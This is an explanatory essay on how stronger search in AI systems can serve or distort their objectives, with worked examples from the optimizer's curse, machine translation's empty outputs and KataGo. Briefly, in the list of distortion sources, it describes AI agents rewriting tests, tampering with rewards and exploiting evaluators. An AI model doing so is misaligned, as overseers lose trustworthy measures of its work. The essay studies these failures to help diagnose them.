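# Do powerful search components serve or distort the objectives of the AI systems that contain them?

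## What it means for a search component to serve its host's objective

A search component is the part of an AI system that generates many candidate solutions to a problem, scores each of them and keeps the best. Go programs use one to examine sequences of moves, and robot controllers use planners that compare possible movements. Some software-repair tools run genetic algorithms that edit code until it passes its tests, and a mathematics system may draw many proofs from a language model and submit one. The host system is the program that contains the search component. It gives the search component a number to maximise, which is meant to help achieve the host's purpose, such as winning games or fixing bugs.

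Stronger search often makes the whole system better, as designers generally expect. But the score a search component raises is a stand-in for the system's purpose, and Demski and Garrabrant (2019) observe in *Embedded Agency* that strong optimisation magnifies small gaps between a stated goal and the real one. A component can therefore become very good at raising its score while the system gets worse at its job.

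### Propose, score, select

In a satellite navigation app, the driver enters a destination, a routine lists possible routes, a traffic model predicts how many minutes each will take, and the app displays the route with the shortest predicted time.

The host system is the app, and its intended objective is to get the driver there quickly and safely, whether or not anything in the app measures this. The search component is the routine that lists and compares routes. The evaluator, which computes the score, is the traffic model. The score is the negative of the predicted time, so shorter trips score higher. In other systems the evaluator might be a neural network that estimates who is winning a game, a suite of software tests, or a reward model, which is a network trained to predict how highly people would rate an output. The search budget is the amount of searching, measured here in routes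 compared and in other systems in positions visited or answers sampled.

The interface is everything the search component can read, write and run inside its host. It is narrow in the navigation app, because the routine can only read the map and call the traffic model. A language-model agent that can edit files on the same computer as its grading script has a much wider interface.

Suppose the map lists a farm track as a fast road. A route along the track has an excellent predicted time but is actually very slow. This route is an exploit, meaning a candidate that scores high because the evaluator is wrong about it or because something has interfered with the evaluator. A routine that compares three routes along main roads will probably never propose the track, but one that compares ten thousand routes probably will, and will then choose it.

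The driver's watch can reveal this mistake, but the predicted time cannot, because it is the quantity the routine has driven down. The watch provides an independent measure, which is a check of the intended objective that the search component did not optimise against. With such a measure, we can test whether the component serves its host by raising the search budget and recording both the score and the independent measure. The component inherits the host's objective if both improve, and distorts it if the score improves while the independent measure stalls or falls. These terms describe the component's effect over a range of budgets, not what it "wants", and the same component can inherit at a small budget and distort at a large one.

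Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) propose a ratio to measure this in *No Free Checker*, a survey of roughly 150 evaluators for robots. The ratio is based on how much training improves a robot's policy, the network that chooses its movements. It is the gain measured by a panel of evaluators that the policy never trained against, divided by the gain measured by the evaluator it did train against. A result of one means that the panel measured the same gain as the training evaluator, zero means that it measured none, and a negative result means that the panel's scores fell while the training score rose. The ratio becomes unstable when the training score has barely moved, so they recommend reporting both gains beside it.

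### The optimizer's curse

Picking the option with the highest score makes that score misleading, even when the evaluator has no systematic fault. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed this for business decisions in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Suppose an analyst estimates the value of several projects, and the company picks the one with the highest estimate. Each estimate is unbiased, meaning that its errors average out to zero. The winning estimate is still too high on average, because picking the highest favors projects that were overestimated as well as projects that are good.

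Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that compares the winning project with the truly best one. The winner's estimate is at least as high as the best project's, and its true value is no higher. The winner's overestimate is therefore at least as large as the best project's. Since the best project's overestimate averages zero, the winner's averages at least zero.

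The size of the effect depends on how many options there are and how much they differ. For three projects of equal true value with independent, normally distributed errors, Smith and Winkler calculate an expected disappointment of 0.85 standard deviations of the error. For ten projects, it is 1.54. Real differences between the projects reduce it. If the three true values lie one standard deviation apart, it falls to 0.54, a figure Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected from 0.22. Errors shared by all the estimates also reduce it, because they raise or lower every estimate together without changing the ranking.

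Search can still be a good idea despite this, as a numerical example shows. Suppose each candidate's true value is drawn from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), and its score is that value plus an independent evaluator error from the same distribution. The score then has a variance of 1 + 1 = 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41.

The calculation also depends on how far the best of n draws lies above the average. For a standard normal distribution with density φ and cumulative probability Φ, the expected largest of n draws is n∫xΦ(x)ⁿ⁻¹φ(x)dx, a special case of the formula in *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022). This is about 1.54 for 10 draws, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. The scores have a standard deviation of 1.41, so the best of 100 candidates has an expected score of 2.51 × 1.41, or about 3.55. True value and error contribute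 equally to the spread of scores, so on average half of the winner's score, about 1.77, is true value and the other half is error.

The winner's score is twice its true value. But a candidate picked at random is worth 0 on average, so searching through 100 candidates still gains 1.77, and searching through 1,000 would gain 2.29. At any search budget, half of every increase in the score is a real gain in value, so this search component inherits by the definition above.

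The disappointment is also easy to remove. Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian correction, which pulls each estimate towards what one would have expected beforehand. Here the correction halves every score, so the same candidate still wins and only the forecast changes. Demski and Garrabrant point out that for some odder patterns of error the correction also improves the choice. They add that a true Bayesian estimate often takes too much computation and is only as trustworthy as its assumptions.

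### A rare exploit

We can replace the noisy evaluator with an almost perfect one, whose score equals the true value for 999 candidates in 1,000. The remaining candidate is an exploit, which scores higher than every ordinary candidate but has a true value of −5.

If a batch of n candidates contains no exploit, the search picks the truly best one. The probability of that is 0.999ⁿ. If the batch contains an exploit, the search picks it and the host gets −5. The expected true value is the average of these two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

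- For 10 candidates: 0.990 × 1.54 − 0.010 × 5 = 1.47
- For 100 candidates: 0.905 × 2.51 − 0.095 × 5 = 1.79
- For 1,000 candidates: 0.368 × 3.24 − 0.632 × 5 = −1.97

| Candidates | Noisy evaluator: expected score of the winner | Noisy evaluator: expected true value | Rare exploit: chance of meeting one | Rare exploit: expected true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.0% | 1.47 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 9.5% | 1.79 |
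| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 63.2% | −1.97 |

With the rare exploit, the expected true value peaks at about 1.9, with around 50 candidates. Beyond about 470 candidates, the host would do better to pick one at random. The reversal comes quickly because the gains from search without exploits grow so slowly. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) approximates the expected best of n normal draws as (0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴. Going from 10 candidates to 1,000 roughly doubles this value but raises the chance of meeting an exploit about sixtyfold.

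The two cases differ in a candidate's expected true value given its score, at the very top of the score range. With the noisy evaluator, the expected true value is half the score, however high the score is. With the rare exploit, it equals the score until the scores reach the range where exploits begin, then drops to −5. Because a larger search budget leads to the selection of higher-scoring candidates, it steadily raises the expected true value of the selected candidate in the noisy case, but in the exploit case it eventually causes that sharp drop.

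Demski and Garrabrant call the noisy kind of failure "regressional" and the sudden kind "extremal", and they warn that extremal failure shows few signs while optimisation is weak. The numbers here support that warning, since with 10 candidates the host loses an average of 0.07 to the exploit, which few engineers would notice.

Both kinds fall under Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control. Marilyn Strathern gave the law its usual wording in 1997: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". That wording is too broad for the noisy evaluator, whose score is still a usable target as long as no one assumes it is accurate.

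Many real evaluators lie between the two examples. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) analyses heavy-tailed errors, in which extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution. In the worst cases, optimising the score leaves the true value no higher than it would be without optimisation. In milder cases, the true value can keep rising despite the errors.

### Accuracy on ordinary samples and accuracy under search

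Engineers commonly test an evaluator on pairs of candidates, counting how often the better one gets the higher score. The noisy evaluator ranks 75 per cent of random pairs correctly and the almost perfect one 99.8 per cent, yet the almost perfect one ruins the host's results when the search considers 1,000 candidates. Examining ordinary samples more closely might not help, because a test set of 500 random candidates has a 61 per cent chance of containing no exploit.

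The test averages over all candidates, whereas search uses only the ones at the top. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves that when a system submits its highest-scoring answer, the chance that this answer is correct converges to the share of correct answers in the highest score band as the number of answers grows. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion for training a language model against a reward model. It calculates the effects of reversing the reward model's ranking of the best answers and of the worst. Errors among the best answers look tolerable under light training but make quality collapse under heavy training. Once training is moderately strong, a reward model that ranks only the top tenth correctly does nearly as well as a perfect one.

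In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) measured how well a reward model's accuracy predicts the results of optimising against it. They trained ten reward models on data with different shares of the labels flipped, then treated each in turn as the truth while optimising against the others. Accuracy correlated with the quality of the result at 0.75 when the search chose the best of several answers, and at 0.64 under PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that changes the language model itself and so optimises harder. Reward models of similar accuracy led to quite different results.

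*RewardBench 2* (2025) reports more favourable results. Reward models score about 20 points lower on this benchmark than on its predecessor, but their accuracy on it correlates highly with their usefulness both for choosing answers and for training. Harder test questions evidently make accuracy more informative. A correlation across many reward models can help identify which are better overall, but it cannot rule out a rare exploit in any one of them.

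An experiment with a robot arm shows how a reward model's average accuracy can hide the failure that matters. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a robot policy to open the middle of three drawers. The policy was scored by Robometer, a reward model that estimates from camera images whether the robot has succeeded. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Robometer's accuracy at telling successes from failures was 0.850, but most of those failures were attempts that made little progress. Its accuracy at telling successes from attempts that opened the wrong drawer was 0.539.

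Training against Robometer raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points and the rate of wrong-drawer failures by 10.9. When Luo and colleagues trained on the simulator's record of whether the task was complete, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures hardly changed. Before training, Robometer gave successes an average score of 0.64 and wrong-drawer failures 0.61, compared with 0.32 for all attempts. Because both scored above the overall average, training against Robometer made both more common. The fault carried over to a physical robot, which failed by opening the wrong drawer in 24.2 per cent of trials after training on Robometer and in 10.0 per cent after training on the completion record.

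The result also complicates the definition of inheriting, because an independent measure may cover only part of the objective. The success rate alone would suggest that the policy had inherited the objective, but a count of wrongly opened drawers shows that the policy distorted it.

Luo and colleagues suggest collecting attempts from the policy before training it, labeling those that show the suspected failure, and checking whether they score higher than the attempts they would replace. This check gave the right prediction in all nine of their studies, but it requires someone to have thought of the failure beforehand.

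An evaluator also does more harm by accepting a bad candidate than by rejecting a good one, because the search may stop at the bad candidate but can usually find another good one. For this reason, the olympiad mathematics system in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) ends its search only when all 16 judgements, eight from each of two models, approve a proof.

Wan and colleagues distinguish between candidates produced by a search against the score and candidates that arose without one. They hold that good average accuracy is enough for ranking the latter, but that a single rare region of wrong scores can make an evaluator unusable for training a policy. The distinction is useful, but less sharp than it looks. In the rare-exploit example, the candidates are generated at random rather than by a search for the evaluator's mistakes, yet picking the top one of 1,000 is enough to make those rare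 mistakes harmful.

### Five possible sources of distortion

A divergence between the score and the independent measure has five possible causes, and each needs a different fix. The most obvious is that the evaluator made mistakes.

1. Errors in the score. The evaluator is wrong about some candidates and the search finds them, as with the farm track and the wrong drawer. The search component has done exactly what its host asked of it.

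2. Weaknesses of the search itself. A routine may discard good candidates before scoring them, or spend its whole budget on near-copies of one idea. Improving the evaluator would do nothing for a host with this problem.

3. Changes the search makes to the evaluator's training data. Many evaluators go on learning from the candidates that the search produces. A navigation app that sends all its drivers down one side street gathers plenty of data about that street and little about the alternatives. Wan and colleagues note that a correction to an evaluator can stop holding after the next round of training, because the policy has moved on to different behaviour. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe evaluators and policies that adapt to each other and settle on shared blind spots.

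4. Write access to the evaluator. If the interface lets the search component change the tests, the logs or the recorded score, changing them may be the cheapest way to a high number. Wang and colleagues list rewritten tests and tampered rewards among the exploits of agents that write code and use tools. Even a flawless evaluator offers no protection here, since the component can alter what it computes.

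5. Tendencies a trained component brings with it. A route-listing routine has no history, but a language model arrives with habits from its own training, and Wang and colleagues cite evidence that shortcuts learned on one task carry over to others. Demski and Garrabrant treat the wider problem of parts working at cross purposes as "subsystem alignment". It includes the possibility, known as mesa-optimization, that a search through a rich enough space turns up a candidate that itself searches, for something else.

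## Exact search in machine translation

Machine translation offers an unusually good test of stronger search, because researchers can improve the search while keeping everything else, including the translation model, fixed. They can even make the search exact, so that it always finds the highest-scoring translation. If exact search still produces bad translations, the score must be at fault.

### How a translation model scores a sentence

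A neural translation model builds a translation one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, often about 32,000, based on the source sentence and the tokens chosen so far. One of these tokens is an end symbol, which completes the translation.

The probability of a whole translation is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Programs take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. For a source sentence x and a translation with tokens y₁ to yₙ, the score is:

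log P(y | x) = log P(y₁ | x) + log P(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Every probability is below 1, so every logarithm is negative and each extra token lowers the score. Suppose the model gives each token of a good translation a probability of 0.5, which has a natural logarithm of −0.69. A good 10-token translation then scores −6.93, and a good 20-token translation scores −13.86. Suppose the model also gives a probability of 1 in 10,000 to the end symbol as the first token, which would make the translation empty. The empty translation's score has only one term, −9.21, so it is lower than the 10-token translation's score but higher than the 20-token one's, even though drawing tokens at random according to their probabilities would produce an empty translation only once in 10,000 attempts.

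Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, give a real example from a Chinese–English model translating a headline about a bombing in Thailand. The translation "The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people" has 12 tokens, including the full stop and the end symbol, and a log probability of −9.60, or about 1 in 15,000. The empty translation is more probable, at −7.91, or about 1 in 2,700.

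### Beam search

A program cannot check every possible translation, since a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows more 20-token sequences than there are atoms in the observable universe. Most translation programs use beam search, which keeps a fixed number of partial translations, known as the beam width. With a width of 10, it works as follows:

1. Keep the ten most probable first tokens.
2. Extend each of them with every token in the vocabulary, adding the new token's log-probability to the score.
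3. Keep the ten highest-scoring results. Completed translations stay on the list as they are and compete with the longer ones.
4. Repeat until the translation at the top of the list is complete.

With a width of 1, this becomes greedy search, which simply takes the most probable token each time.

Beam search can easily miss an empty translation that has the highest score. It keeps the empty translation only if the end symbol is among the ten most probable first tokens, and a token with a probability of 1 in 2,700 usually is not. Once the search has dropped the empty translation, it cannot return to it, even when the scores of all the remaining translations have fallen below the empty translation's score of −7.91.

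Widening the beam finds translations with higher model scores, but researchers noticed early on that these translations were not always better. Koehn and Knowles reported in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (2017) that the best width ranged from 4 to about 30, depending on the language pair. In *Breaking the Beam Search Curse* (2018), Yang, Huang and Ma described widths above 5 as harmful and traced the damage to the length of the translations.

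### What exact search found

*On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) describes a search that is guaranteed to find the translation the model scores highest. It starts with the score of the translation that beam search found, then explores possible translations depth first, following one partial translation as far as it can before trying another. Because extra tokens can only lower a score, it can abandon a partial translation as soon as its score falls below that of the best complete translation so far. It always tries the end symbol first, which often gives it a high score to beat early on. In the Thai example, the empty translation would make −7.91 the score to beat, and the search could discard every partial translation that scored less.

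This pruning makes exact search feasible. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) proves that finding the most probable output is NP-hard in general, so probably no method is fast in every case. In *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding*, Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar (2022) needed at most 1,000 runs of the model for about half of their sentences, but around 100,000 for some.

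Stahlberg and Byrne translated 2,169 sentences from English to German with a standard "base"-size Transformer, the type of neural network behind most modern language models. They measured quality with BLEU, which scores translations from 0 to 100 by counting how many of their sequences of one to four words also occur in human reference translations. BLEU also penalises output that is too short overall. It is independent of the search, which does not use the references. They also counted search errors, the sentences for which a search misses the translation that the model scores highest.

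| Search | BLEU | Search errors | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0.0% |
| Beam search, width 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0.0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0.0% | 51.8% |

Exact search found the highest-scoring translation of every sentence, but these translations were almost worthless. For more than half of the sentences, including nearly all of those longer than 40 tokens, the highest-scoring translation was empty.

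The table also shows that beam search never returned an empty translation. Each of the 51.8 per cent of sentences whose highest-scoring translation was empty therefore counts as a search error, and these make up about nine-tenths of beam search's errors. So in most of its errors, beam search failed to find an output that no user would want.

Search serves the translation program's objective when the beam grows from 1 to 10, but distorts it when the search becomes exact. The program had worked because its search was too weak to expose the fault in its score. Stahlberg and Byrne conclude that such systems need "just the right amount of beam search errors". An ordinary upgrade would not have removed this protection, because a beam of width 100 took ten times as long as one of width 10 and still made search errors on 53.6 per cent of sentences.

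Other network designs had the same fault. The highest-scoring translation was empty for 47.7 per cent of sentences with an LSTM, an older recurrent design, and for 41.2 per cent with SliceNet, a convolutional network. The figure fell to 25.8 per cent with a larger and highly tuned Transformer, which also had the best BLEU score with beam search, at 31.7. A better model therefore reduced the problem but was far from removing it.

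### Correcting the length

The bias toward short output remained when empty translations were forbidden. Stahlberg and Byrne required each translation to be at least a quarter as long as its source sentence, and exact search then returned many translations that were only slightly longer than this minimum.

They next fixed the length exactly. When exact search had to match the length of the beam-search translation, both methods got a BLEU of 37.0. When it had to match the length of the human reference, it got 37.9, but a translation program in real use has no reference. These results suggest that the model's score works reasonably well for comparing translations of equal length and fails mainly when lengths differ. Yoshida and colleagues found the same with their Chinese–English model. Its most probable translations of a given length were nearly always fluent and relevant if the length allowed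 a complete sentence.

A common fix is length normalisation, which divides the score by the number of tokens. This makes exact search harder because adding a token can now raise the score, so a partial translation with a low score may later improve. Stahlberg and Byrne therefore kept a separate score threshold for each possible length.

| Search | BLEU, ordinary score | BLEU, normalised score |
|---|---|---|
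| Beam search, width 10 | 37.0 | 36.3 |
| Beam search, width 30 | 36.7 | 36.3 |
| Exact | 27.2 | 36.4 |

The fixed-length and normalisation results cover only the 48.3 per cent of sentences for which the slower searches finished in time. These sentences were probably easier than average, which would explain why all the BLEU scores are higher than before. Normalisation raised exact search's BLEU score from 27.2 to 36.4. That was only 0.1 points above normalised beam search and still below the 37.0 of ordinary beam search.

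Normalisation corrects the length of translations but does not make the score a good measure of their quality. Yoshida and colleagues point out that a model may give a small probability to copying the source sentence, and a copy is already about the right length. Dividing by length also favours any translation that starts badly and continues predictably, because many near-certain tokens raise its average. In *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* (2020), Eikema and Aziz describe earlier studies in which wider beams produced more of both kinds of output.

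### Why the most probable translation can be bad

Stahlberg and Byrne regard the empty translations as model errors. Yoshida and colleagues argue that even a perfectly trained model could have this problem. They imagine a sentence with 20 equally likely good translations, and training data that sometimes contains one of 10 bad outputs instead. A good translation remains the most probable output as long as fewer than a third of the examples are bad. For a task with 2¹⁰⁰ good answers, such as writing the abstract of a scientific paper, the bad fraction would have to be below about 8 in 10³⁰. The probability is split among so many good answers that a very rare mistake can be more probable than any one of them.

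A comparison of two tasks supports this explanation. Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar trained the same type of Transformer to translate and to correct grammar, a task with far fewer acceptable answers. Translation quality peaked at a beam width of 4 and then fell sharply, while grammar correction levelled off at a width of about 10, beyond which beam search made no search errors.

Training methods also contribute to empty translations. *Sampling-Based Approximations to Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (2021) cites evidence that the empty translation is more often the most probable output when models are trained with label smoothing, which teaches them to leave a little probability for every token, including the end symbol. But label smoothing cannot be the whole cause, because the translation models of Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar were trained without it.

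The score may therefore be accurate as a probability and still be the wrong thing to maximise, because users want a good translation and the most probable single sequence of tokens often isn't one.

### Changing the score

If the score is at fault, changing it should make exact search safe. *Jam or Cream First?* (Stahlberg and Kumar, 2022) tested this with a training method called SCONES. In an ordinary model, the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1, so two equally good words can't both score close to 1. SCONES trains the model to judge separately whether each token could continue a valid translation, so both words can score high.

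For German to English, the ordinary model scored 23.7 BLEU with exact search and 39.6 with beam search. With SCONES, exact search scored 39.1 and beam search 39.3. The SCONES scores come from the setting that held up best under exact search, which only lightly penalises tokens missing from the reference translation. Beam search, the method in everyday use, did best with a heavier penalty, scoring 40.3, but the heaviest penalties made exact search fail much as it did with the ordinary model.

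Wu, Lei and Monz (2025), in *Calibrating Translation Decoding with Quality Estimation on LLMs*, trained translation models to assign higher probability to translations that a separate quality model rated higher. Before this training, beam search of width 5 did worse than using a quality model to pick the best of 10 samples. Afterwards, it matched picking the best of 100. Translations also improved on a different quality measure, and human raters preferred the new model's output for 106 of 200 English–Chinese translations and the old model's for 32. Beam search of width 5 is still a weak search, so these results do not establish how well the trained models would translate with exact search.

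Another option is minimum Bayes risk decoding, which samples many translations and picks the one that agrees best with the others on average, rather than the most probable one. This disfavors empty translations, because they agree with almost none of the others. *Noisy-Channel Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2026) develops the method further.

### Current language models

Translation software still mostly uses weak search. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) reports that beam widths of 4 to 10 remain standard. *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation* (2026) found that widening the beam to 7 helped for only about half of the languages. For open-ended writing, language models more often draw tokens at random, according to the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025).

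The most probable outputs of general language models can be just as bad. Yoshida and colleagues ran exact search on LLaMA-7B, a 2023 model with 7 billion parameters, and found that the most probable response was empty for 70.7 per cent of prompts. For Alpaca and Guanaco, versions of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, the figures were 16 and 7.7 per cent. The problem may be smaller in today's much stronger models.

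*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) uses a biased coin to explain why the most probable text is unusual. If a coin lands heads 90 per cent of the time, the most probable result of 100 tosses is 100 heads. But this happens only about once in 38,000 runs, and a typical run includes about ten tails. Similarly, text made up of the most probable word at every step tends to be flat and repetitive.

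Some recent work nevertheless gets good results by pushing language models towards their more probable outputs. In *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025), Karan and Du raise the probability of each complete output to a power, which makes probable outputs much more common, and they report better reasoning without further training. In *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026), Talwar, Nemeth and Moss found that an approximate version of the method raised the accuracy of the base model Qwen2.5-7B on competition mathematics from 39.0 to 70.6 per cent. When they trained the same model to match the intended probabilities more closely, its answers became very short. The approximate method had avoided this failure only because it never came close to matching those probabilities, just as beam search had avoided empty translations.

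The instruction-tuned version of the model did not collapse. It scored 78.4 per cent with the closer match, the best result of any method tested, compared with 73.1 per cent for ordinary sampling. Talwar and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from instruction tuning how long an answer should be.

Apart from the problem of length, a more probable answer is not always more likely to be correct. *When are likely answers right?* (Zenn and Geiping, 2026) compared eight ways of generating answers on six benchmarks. Across different questions, more probable answers were usually more likely to be correct, perhaps because models are more confident on easy questions. But a search chooses among answers to the same question, and among 32 such answers, the correlation between probability and correctness averaged about zero on every benchmark except the mathematics one.

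Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, again kept the model fixed, but compared two scores for a beam search that chose between whole steps of reasoning instead of single tokens. One score was the model's own average log-probability per token, which is normalised for length. With this score, widening the beam from 1 to 4 lowered a Llama model's accuracy from 59.7 to 54.3 per cent, although the standard error at width 4 was 3.4 points. The other score came from a separate model trained to judge whether each step was correct. With that score, the same widening raised accuracy from 59.2 to 65.4 per cent.

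Dalal and colleagues attribute the decline to the optimizer's curse. But independent random errors alone would not cause a decline, as the earlier noisy evaluator example showed. If the decline is real, the model must systematically assign too much probability to some of the wrong steps.

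## Tree search in the Go program KataGo

The rules of Go determine the result of every game, so a Go program can learn from the outcomes of its own games. Most of the translation models in the previous section, by contrast, learned only to imitate human translations.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid. Adjacent stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures a group by occupying every empty point next to it. A group that encloses two separate empty spaces is safe, because the opponent cannot fill both at once. The game ends when both players pass, and the player who controls more of the board wins.

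KataGo, which David Wu published in 2019, is the strongest open-source Go program and plays far better than any human in even games. Its intended objective is to win. The search component is Monte Carlo tree search, which examines possible continuations. The evaluator is a value network, which estimates KataGo's chance of winning from a position. The search budget is the number of visits per move, and each visit follows one line of play. The interface is narrow, since the search can examine positions and call the network but cannot alter the rules or the result. Game results provide an independent measure of how well the search serves the objective.

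### How the search chooses a move

Alongside the value network, KataGo has a policy network, which gives each legal move a probability according to how promising it looks. The two are really outputs of a single neural network. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, describe how the search uses them to build a tree of continuations from the current position. Each visit has three steps:

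1. Follow moves down the tree, choosing one at each position, until reaching a position that is not in the tree yet.
2. Add this position and estimate its value with the value network. If the game is over at this point, use the actual result instead.
3. Include the new value in the average of every position along the path.

A formula called PUCT chooses the moves in step 1. When it is KataGo's turn, the search follows the move c with the highest total of:

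V(c) + α × P(c) × √(N − 1) / (1 + n(c))

V(c) is the average value of the positions examined after move c, and P(c) is the policy network's probability for that move. N is the number of positions in the part of the tree that starts from the current position, n(c) is the number in the part that starts with move c, and α is a constant. The second term is a bonus for moves that look promising but have not been examined much.

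Suppose α is 1, the search has examined three moves, and N is 101:

| Move | Average value | Policy probability | Positions examined | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.50 | 60 | 0.08 | 0.68 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.30 | 30 | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| C | 0.52 | 0.20 | 10 | 0.18 | 0.70 |

The next visit goes to C, although C has the lowest average. If C's average stays the same, two more visits shrink its bonus enough for A to take the lead.

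On the opponent's turn, the search subtracts the bonus and follows the move with the lowest total, since the opponent will presumably play whatever is worst for KataGo. When the budget runs out, KataGo usually plays the move it has examined most.

This procedure partly protects against errors in the value network. The navigation app immediately chose a route with a wrongly high score. KataGo visits a move with a wrongly high value more often, and examines the opponent's replies during those visits. If one reply refutes the move, the move's average value falls. The protection fails when the value network makes the same mistake about nearly all the positions that follow.

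### Learning from finished games

KataGo learns by playing against itself. After each game, training adjusts the policy network to imitate the search's choices and the value network to predict who won. The improved networks make the search stronger, which produces better games to learn from. By the time Wang and colleagues ran their experiments, this process had used the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on one V100 graphics processor. Without any search, the resulting policy network played about as well as a top-100 European player.

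Stronger search normally helps KataGo to win mainly because training on game results corrects the errors that the search exposes in the value network. If the network overrates some kind of position, the search steers towards such positions, KataGo loses games from them, and training lowers their estimated values.

But game results can only correct errors that affect games. KataGo uses the same network for both sides, so if it wrongly evaluates a group as safe, the side that could capture the group is unlikely to try. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) suggests that playing only against an identical opponent may discourage exploration in this way.

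KataGo had already needed extra training for one such gap. Jane Street's blog post *Updates and a New Run* describes a Go problem that modern programs all got wrong. Wu trained KataGo for a week on 28 graphics processors, using self-play that concentrated on this problem.

### Comparing KataGo with perfect play

KataGo's search might pick out moves that its value network overrates. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) tested KataGo's choices on endgame positions that divide into separate regions, so another program can calculate perfect play. A move counted as correct if it preserved the best possible result.

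| Test positions | Number | Correct without search | Correct with 100 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems from a book on Go mathematics | 22 | 58.2% | 73.6% |
| Modified versions of these problems | 22 | 61.8% | 77.3% |
| Positions from perfectly played games | 126 | 94.3% | 98.3% |
| Easier versions of one problem | 371 | 99.6% | 99.7% |

A small search improved the results on all four sets. Husna and Müller then doubled the search budget ten times, to 102,400 visits. The success rate of a much weaker network rose steadily on the first three sets, reaching about 60 per cent on the book problems, while that of the strong network in the table rose at first and then began to fall. The fall is only modest evidence that long searches do harm, because the two hardest sets contain just 22 problems each, and one problem changes the result by 4.5 percentage points.

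In one problem, four moves win. KataGo began to choose one of them after about 1,600 visits, but with a longer search that move's estimated value fell and KataGo switched to a losing move. Throughout the search, it had given the losing moves high chances of winning. In another problem, only one move wins, but after 25,600 visits the search was spending nearly all its visits on a losing move.

These mistakes resemble the optimizer's curse. When the value network barely distinguishes winning moves from losing ones, small errors in its estimates decide which move looks best, and further search may replace one error with another. In that case, the earlier correct choice was partly luck, as Husna and Müller suggest. In the rare exploit described in the first section, by contrast, a larger budget made the search select something much worse than an average candidate.

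Husna and Müller also describe work by Haque and colleagues on Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that uses the same kind of search. The program found many more optimal moves with more training and with deeper search. In some positions, though, a small search replaced the network's correct first choice with a wrong move.

The endgame tests included positions from perfectly played games in which a single type of move was best. With 100 visits, KataGo preserved the win in 97.6 per cent of these positions but found a move of the best type in only 85.0 per cent. Husna and Müller think it looks for any win rather than the strongest move. That is good enough for winning games, but it matters to the many players who use KataGo to study.

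### Lookahead pathology

Searching more can also lead to worse decisions because of how a search combines the values it finds. Researchers discovered this effect, called lookahead pathology, in the 1980s while studying minimax search. Minimax assumes that both players choose their best moves, and passes the value of the best line back up the tree. In some artificial games, it made worse decisions when it looked further ahead.

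*Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022) summarises a 2010 analysis by Nau and colleagues, who found the pathology strongest when players have many legal moves, nearby positions have unrelated values, and the evaluator can give only a few different scores. If nearby values are unrelated, a deeper search picks the highest and lowest of many unrelated errors at each level. Nau and colleagues found that the pathology was not widespread in real games, although it occurred in some parts of chess and in variants of the board game Kalah.

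Go has many legal moves, but KataGo doesn't fit the other two conditions well. One extra stone often leaves the prospects on most of the board unchanged, and the value network can output any score in a continuous range.

Nguyen and Ramanujan asked whether Monte Carlo tree search could have the same problem. They invented games in which every position is either won or lost. A player in a winning position always has at least one move that keeps the win. Each of the other moves loses it with a fixed probability, which they call the critical rate. When this rate is 1, each winning position has only one winning move.

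In a game with a critical rate of 1, two legal moves in each position and an evaluator that is always right, looking one move ahead separates the good move from the bad one perfectly, with values of 1 and −1. But Monte Carlo tree search also averages in the values of later positions. Five moves later, the first player is winning in 68.8 per cent of the positions that can follow the good move and 65.6 per cent of those that can follow the bad one. This difference halves with every further move, and with ten legal moves in each position it would fall to a tenth each time. A search that spreads its visits evenly therefore separates the two moves less clearly as it looks deeper.

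Nguyen and Ramanujan prove that the pathology occurs in such games, even with a perfect evaluator, if the constant that controls exploration is at least √(N³ / (2 ln N)), where N is the search budget. Their proof is for UCT, an older relative of PUCT that has no policy network. For a budget of 1,000, the constant would have to be about 8,500, although the values only range from −1 to 1. The theorem thus applies to a search in which the average values found so far have almost no effect on which moves are explored. Practical programs give these averages much more weight.

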